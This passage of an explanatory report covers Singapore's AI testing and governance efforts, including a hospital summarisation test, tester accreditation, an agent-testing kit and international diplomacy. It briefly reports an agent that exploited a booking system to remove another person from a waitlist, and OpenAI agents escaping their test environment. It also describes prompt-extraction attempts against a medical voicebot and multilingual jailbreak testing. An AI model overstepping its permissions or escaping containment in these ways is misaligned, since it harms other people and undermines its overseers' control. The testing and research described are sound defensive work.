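One application tested was Changi General Hospital's. It uses a fine-tuned version of Anthropic's model Claude to read the reports doctors write after examining a patient's colon and any tissue removed from it. The application extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of growths called polyps, and uses them to recommend when the patient should return, following American medical guidelines. The hospital wanted to use it on a large scale without a person checking every summary, so it needed an automatic check it could trust.

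The hospital already had a widely used open-source score for the quality of summaries. But a summary can be good overall and still get the number of polyps wrong, which could make it worthless to a doctor. The testing firm SoftServe therefore compared each extracted fact, and separately the recommendation, with the answers medical experts had given, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025). It also wrote the guidelines as computer code, which always gives the same recommendation for the same facts, and used this code to check whether the application's advice followed from the facts the application had extracted. SoftServe also checked for contradictions, such as a report that listed no growths of a certain type but gave a size for the largest one.

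SoftServe ran these checks on about 100 anonymised reports. In some cases the application made the right recommendation despite getting a fact wrong, so a test of the final recommendation alone would have counted them as successes. This can happen when two findings would each justify an early return visit, because the application can miss one and still give the right date. If another patient had only the missed finding, the same error could lead to a wrong date. SoftServe also found that extracting the facts one at a time seemed to be much more accurate than extracting them all at once, which gave the hospital a specific way to improve the system.

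All this took roughly 30 hours of work, which is not much for a medical tool. But 100 reports are too few to justify removing the human check. Even if the application had made no mistakes on them, its true error rate could have been as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. SoftServe suggested that about 1,000 examples would be needed to estimate accuracy in real use. It also did not carry out a planned check of whether the experts' own answers were consistent with the guidelines. The hospital and SoftServe kept the error rates confidential, and the published case study does not show whether the hospital changed the application afterwards.

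### The sandbox and accredited testers

IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. Each test lasts up to three months and ends in a published case study or report, according to the OECD's database entry *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Results still stay with the company and its tester unless they agree to share them. Regulators may observe, but a company can keep them out. Regulators who take part are not expected to give any assurance that the application complies with their rules.

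Participants in the pilot had asked for a way to recognise good testers. Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026, two days before ATxSummit opened. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. The AI Verify Foundation checks a firm's track record, finances, capacity and technical competence, for example against the starter kit. Firms must also commit to doing business in Singapore, according to the foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, so the programme also serves industrial policy. The foundation states that accreditation is "not a guarantee or certification" that AI systems are completely safe. A test covers only agreed risks at one moment, and a later update to the system may make its findings out of date.

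AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan became the first five accredited firms on 14 October 2026. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that they went through technical, operational and financial evaluations. All five had been testers in the pilot and had shown interest in accreditation by May. Their experience is a good reason to start with them, but it doesn't show how demanding the evaluation is, which will be easier to judge once the foundation has rejected an applicant or refused a renewal.

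Customers also need testers to be impartial. The company that wants a good result usually chooses the tester and may pay it, and a tester that finds too many faults may not be hired again. UKAS describes accreditation as confirming a certifier's "competence, impartiality and consistent approach", but the criteria the foundation published before the launch do not mention impartiality. Fion Lee-Madan of the testing firm Asenion said at the summit that accreditation would let firms prove their independence, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). For accreditation to do that, the foundation would at least need rules on who pays the tester and what else the tester sells to the same client.

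### Testing AI agents

IMDA published a second starter kit, for AI agents, on the day it named the five firms. It released the kit at a separate industry event, not at ATxSummit. Computer Weekly had reported in January that the agency was developing guidelines for testing agents. According to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), the kit has four steps: identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and the agent's activity logs, and keep monitoring and retesting.

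The logs matter because an agent can reach the right result in a bad way. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent in Australia that was asked to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the agent had completed the task might have missed this. The kit therefore has testers examine which tools the agent used, what information it accessed, whether it stayed within its permissions and whether the safeguards worked.

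More than 20 companies that deploy or test agents contributed to the kit, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel, as did Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The kit suits a bank or shop about to deploy an agent. It would have helped much less with OpenAI's agents in July, because they escaped from the company's own test environment before any such customer could have tested them.

### Uptake and results

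The organisers have many figures on participation. AI Verify's first pilot "attracted the interest" of over 50 companies, the foundation had about 200 members by mid-2025, and the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026. The 30 appear to include the original 17, since AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 cases for 2025 and 13 for 2026. Thirteen new cases in a year is respectable for tests that can take months, but it is a tiny share of the AI in use. Membership is an even weaker measure of testing, because a company can join the foundation without testing anything. Download counts for AI Verify or Moonshot would have the same weakness.

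Repeat participation is better evidence. Changi General Hospital, the technology company NCS and the chatbot maker Fourtitude all returned after the pilot with another application and a different tester. They presumably found the first test worthwhile, though publicity and the chance of a subsidy may also have drawn them back.

The clearest published evidence that testing changed a system comes from a medical school at Nanyang Technological University, where students practise on a "voicebot" that plays a patient. Knovel Engineering asked it 29 clinical questions in warm, neutral and curt voices, and also tried to trick it into revealing its instructions, for instance by claiming to be from the quality-assurance team. The school then fixed some of the faults and Knovel tested again. AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)* reports that the voicebot had become better at resisting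 manipulation, but that the update had made its handling of English and Chinese less stable. It also responded no differently to a rude student than to a kind one, a flaw in a tool for teaching empathy.

The foundation says Singapore Airlines also made "several improvements" after its trial of AI Verify. These examples make it likely that testing has improved other systems too. But neither the main report on the pilot nor the foundation's recap of the 2026 summit gives failure rates before and after testing, or identifies any harm that a test prevented. Prevented harm is hard to prove, but the foundation could ask every participant whether it fixed, delayed or withdrew its application after the test, and publish the totals without naming anyone.

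## Ministers, researchers and international cooperation

Foreign companies build most of the AI models that Singapore's banks and hospitals use, and testing them locally gives the government little say in how they are built. Teo (2026), in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, compared this position with aviation, where Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus but could not run a busy airport without taking an interest in how companies make and maintain aircraft.

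At ATxSummit, ministers can meet foreign counterparts in private, sign agreements with them and publicise work done elsewhere. There is plenty of evidence of the publicity, much less of agreements between governments, and very little of what the private meetings achieve.

### Meetings and agreements at the summit

The clearest example of a signed agreement dates from 30 May 2022, the day before that year's event opened, when Teo and Brunei's minister of transport and infocommunications, Abdul Mutalib Yusof, signed a memorandum of understanding on digital cooperation. They signed it at Teo's ministry, but The Star's *Brunei and Singapore enhance digital cooperation* (2022) counts the ceremony among the summit's sideline activities. Such memoranda usually state an intention to work together and bind neither side. Borneo Bulletin's *Minister attends Singapore tech conference* reports that Abdul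 Mutalib also took part in a roundtable on the digital economy and met his Malaysian counterpart. The summit let him do all of this in one trip, though he could have signed the memorandum on any visit.

When the 2022 event closed, an IMDA executive also said that Singapore had "stepped up our efforts to contribute to the Global Partnership on AI", a group of governments that supports work on responsible AI. Motortech.ph's *Asia Tech x Singapore saw 16,600 hybrid attendees from 93 countries* reprints the statement, which gives no details. Singapore was already a founding member of the partnership, so this was at most a promise to do more within it.

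Later editions had more senior guests but fewer documented agreements between governments. Estonia's prime minister, Kaja Kallas, spoke in 2023 about keeping the digital world open, free and secure, according to Data Storage ASEAN. In 2024 the United Nations Development Programme and IMDA launched a 100-day consultation on digital inclusion at the summit. The most prominent agreements at the 2026 edition were with companies, including OpenAI and Google.

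The private meetings take place in a part of the summit called "The Village", according to the speaker page *Mr Tharman Shanmugaratnam* on the Asia Tech x Singapore website. Outsiders can sometimes learn a meeting's title and who attended, and visiting ministers may tell their own press what they said. Brunei's minister, for example, had stressed coordination between ministries. In 2025 Teo announced that a Ministerial Roundtable on Digital Trust would meet that afternoon and would be based on a research document, the Singapore Consensus. She expected it to shape ministers' thinking on "the appropriate policy responses", but she spoke before the meeting, so her speech can't show whether it did.

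Confidentiality is useful because a minister may admit to a problem in private that they would deny in public, but it also makes the value of the meetings very hard to judge. One indirect check is whether governments time their agreements for the summit, and often they don't. Britain's deputy prime minister signed two memoranda with Teo on emerging technologies and data on 28 June 2023, three weeks after that year's summit (Research Professional News, *Nations sign memoranda of understanding on emerging technologies and data cooperation*). A year later, Singapore announced an agreement with Cambodia less than three weeks after the summit (MDDI, *Singapore and Cambodia sign Memorandum of Understanding on Cooperation on Digital Government*, 2024).

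### From research centre to AI safety institute

The government launched the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University during Asia Tech x Singapore in 2022. In May 2024 it designated the centre as the Singapore AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI), the country's main institution for AI safety research.

The designation most likely coincided with the AI Seoul Summit of 21 and 22 May 2024, about a week before ATxSummit. Asia Tech x Singapore lists a testing toolkit, a quantum strategy and a plan for greener data centres among that year's ATxSummit announcements, but no safety institute.

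The institute's most distinctive work is testing AI models in many languages. Developers train and test their models mostly in English, so a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply with the same request in Malay or Telugu. Singapore co-leads testing in an international network of AI safety institutes, and its experts ran joint tests with foreign counterparts in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi and Kiswahili. The tests covered violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, privacy and "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* describes the exercise as a way to build the institutes' skills and develop common methods.

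The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore launches new AI safety initiatives* reports that a separate red-teaming challenge in the Asia-Pacific region found socio-economic biases, which were particularly prominent in languages other than English. The government planned to turn the data into benchmarks for regional concerns, according to MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*. Almost a year later, IMDA was still developing its local benchmarks. Even so, a small multilingual country can do this work well, and American and Chinese developers have less reason to do it themselves.

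Singapore presented both exercises at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. It also launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot there and released the findings at ATxSummit in May.

### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 Singapore hosted a conference of AI safety researchers, the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. The participants came from 11 countries and produced the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore continues efforts to align international AI governance frameworks* summarises its three areas of research:

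- **Risk assessment:** how to measure what an AI system can do and the harm it may cause, with results precise enough for others to repeat, and how to make outside audits possible.
- **Development:** how to specify the behaviour people want, design a system that behaves that way and verify that it does.
- **Control:** how to monitor a system in use and intervene when it goes wrong.

If an AI agent paid a company's invoices, research on risk assessment would help two laboratories reach the same estimate of how often it paid fraudulent ones. Research on development would give the agent a usable definition of a valid invoice and check that it follows that definition in unfamiliar cases. Research on control would help the company notice and stop a strange series of payments. Proposals for control include kill switches and using AI that can't take actions of its own to restrain AI that can, Euronews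 (2025) reported. The researchers also wanted society to be better able to withstand disruption by AI, in case safeguards on the systems fail.

The consensus is about what to study. It does not commit governments to rules or companies to tests, which probably explains why researchers from rival countries could agree on it. Contributors included Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Those who updated the document a year later included Zhang Ya-Qin, who is also Chinese; Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian; and Stuart Russell, Dawn Song and Max Tegmark, who work in the United States. *Strengthening global AI safety*, a commentary on the OECD's AI website, presents the document as a "common language" for governments, including regional groups such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). A ministry with few AI specialists can use it to see which safety problems remain unsolved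 before writing a rule that assumes a solution.

The researchers updated the consensus on 18 May 2026, two days before Teo spoke at ATxSummit. GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era* reports that the new version focuses heavily on societal resilience, autonomous agents and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Societal resilience was already in the 2025 document, so the update was partly a change of emphasis. Teo had predicted in February that systems of interacting agents would feature prominently, and she worried that attacks on them could "easily go out of control". The focus on agents looked well judged after OpenAI's disclosure in July.

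The effect of the consensus is harder to judge. Its priorities matter if funders and laboratories move money or staff towards them. Singapore funds research on responsible AI under a national programme, but it began doing so before the conference. Projects that started because of the consensus would be much better evidence of its influence than further endorsements by ministers.

### A crosswalk with the United States and a proposed standard

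A more immediate problem for companies that operate in several countries is that each country has its own guidance. A *crosswalk* is a table that matches the items in one framework with those in another. At ATxSummit in 2025, Teo announced that Singapore had completed one between its updated AI Verify framework and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both frameworks are voluntary.

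Fairness is one example of such matching. Under Measure 2.11 of the NIST framework, organisations evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. AI Verify's fairness test covers much the same things, so a bank that has run it on a loan-scoring model could use the report as evidence for the NIST item instead of repeating the test for its American business.

But a match between topics doesn't mean that the two frameworks require equally good results. Neither sets a maximum acceptable gap between, say, men and women, so the bank could match every item and still have an unfair model. Teo said that the mapping would help businesses "meet their AI safety obligations in both countries", but both frameworks are voluntary, so it would mostly save work that companies have chosen to do or that their customers demand.

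A common standard would go further by making test results comparable. If two firms test their chatbots with different prompts and grading methods, a customer can't tell whether a better score means a safer chatbot or an easier test. In April 2026 IMDA and Enterprise Singapore, the government agency responsible for national standards, proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026). IMDA's Ng Cher Pong promoted standards as "quiet infrastructure" at a meeting of the two bodies that would have to adopt the proposed standard, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

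The proposal may prove more important than anything ministers have signed at ATxSummit. American and Chinese standards bodies both belong to ISO and IEC, so Singapore would have to find wording that both could accept. ISO and IEC standards are voluntary, but regulators can refer to them in law and companies can write them into contracts. They commonly take about three years to complete, and AI changes a lot in that time, so a standard for general test methods would probably stay useful longer than one that prescribes particular prompts or scores.

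### Agreements made elsewhere

Singapore has had its greatest influence on other countries' AI guidance through ASEAN. The group's digital ministers adopted a *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024, at their own annual meeting, which Singapore hosted. The guide is voluntary and covers the same four areas as Singapore's 2019 framework.

At the February 2026 panel, Teo argued that ASEAN cooperation should begin with dangers that people already see, such as abusive AI-generated images and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Her fellow ministers face angry constituents over such images, and she feared that more theoretical discussions would lose the ministers' attention. This approach is politically sensible, but it could leave the region less prepared for dangers that have not yet caused public anger.

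On 7 July 2026, Minister Josephine Teo spoke at the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. She described ASEAN's agreement on the digital economy, the work with ISO and IEC on testing, and the Singapore Consensus (Teo, 2026, *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Intervention at the Global Dialogue*). She had presented some of this work at ATxSummit, but in Geneva she could present it to governments that do not travel to Singapore.

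The diplomacy became more ambitious after the summer's incidents. In September, Prime Minister Wong and about twenty other leaders signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement about the most capable AI models initiated by Norway and Finland. The leaders called on companies to accept "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", on governments to share reports of serious incidents, and on UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards and enable verification. Singapore does not require such testing at home. The two positions are compatible if the government wants strict rules for the largest developers but does not want to impose them alone.

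In his address to the UN General Assembly on 26 September, foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan urged countries to "explore all options" and named a UN framework convention on AI safeguards as one of them. The headline of the news report, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026), is stronger than his quoted words. A framework convention is a broad treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions but leaves most of the detail for later, as the UN's climate convention did. Balakrishnan also suggested that the world may need an institution to do for AI some of what the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency do in their fields. He did not choose between these two very different models. The telecommunications body sets technical standards, while the atomic agency also sends inspectors.

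He thought it was too late to call for a halt to AI development, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. He wanted common rules instead, and said every state should have a meaningful part in making them. Small states have an obvious interest in helping to make the rules. AsiaOne's *Singapore makes case for multilateralism at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Balakrishnan called it a "clear and present danger" to them when size and coercion decide outcomes.

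Wong made the most concrete proposal on 28 October, when he suggested a pilot at an online meeting of the European Commission and 22 countries. Governments would agree on categories of AI incident, what information to share and how to exchange it securely. In AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), he points out that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although businesses and governments that use them also see serious failures and near misses. This weakens one argument against compulsory reporting within Singapore, that a country with few developers would have little to report. The pilot would be voluntary, and Norway and Finland promised expert talks but gave no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

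| Work | Where governments or researchers agreed or launched it | Part played by ATxSG |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum with Brunei | Teo's ministry, May 2022 | Occasion for the visit |
| Memoranda with Britain | Outside the summit, June 2023 | None documented |
| ASEAN guide | ASEAN digital ministers' meeting, February 2024 | None documented |
| Singapore AISI | Probably timed for the Seoul summit, May 2024 | Launched the original research centre in 2022 |
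| Global AI Assurance Pilot | Paris summit, February 2025 | Released the findings in May 2025 |
| Singapore Consensus | Researchers' conference in Singapore, April 2025 | Basis for a ministers' roundtable in May 2025 |
| Call for control of frontier AI | UN General Assembly, September 2026 | None documented |
| Incident-reporting pilot | Proposed at an online leaders' meeting, October 2026 | None so far |

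### Singapore as a bridge

Supporters of Singapore's diplomacy see the country as a bridge between the United States, China and smaller states. The description is fair when applied to researchers, because the Singapore Consensus has prominent Chinese and Western contributors, and Singapore gave them a place to meet that neither superpower controls.

The evidence is much weaker on relations between the American and Chinese governments. Singapore has matched its testing framework with an American one, and Lee reported that the junior minister Tan Kiat How told a forum on ties with China in September that countries should agree on when a model's capabilities call for extra safeguards. Singapore dealt with each power separately, and neither step required the two to agree on anything. Neither the United States nor China was among the original signatories of the September call. The two were also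 trying to set up their own dialogue on AI safety, for which they may not need a host.

Singapore has convened the Forum of Small States at the UN for more than 30 years, and the group has about 108 members, according to Teo (2026) in *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the United Nations Office*. This long record gives Singapore its standing with smaller states. ASEAN's guide shows that Singapore's neighbours will adopt its ideas when adoption is voluntary. They have been slower to join it in supporting firmer international oversight, and Singapore was the only ASEAN member on the list when Finland published the September call.

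ATxSummit can help governments cooperate even though they sign most of their agreements elsewhere. ASEAN's ministers would naturally adopt an ASEAN guide at an ASEAN meeting, and a treaty on AI would need the UN or another body with wide membership. But officials can use the conference to test an idea before they have to defend it in public. Wong's pilot will need that kind of preparation, because governments must agree on what counts as a serious incident and companies must trust them with embarrassing information. Both groups already come to ATxSummit, and if one of its closed roundtables produced an agreed list of incident categories, the public could check it.
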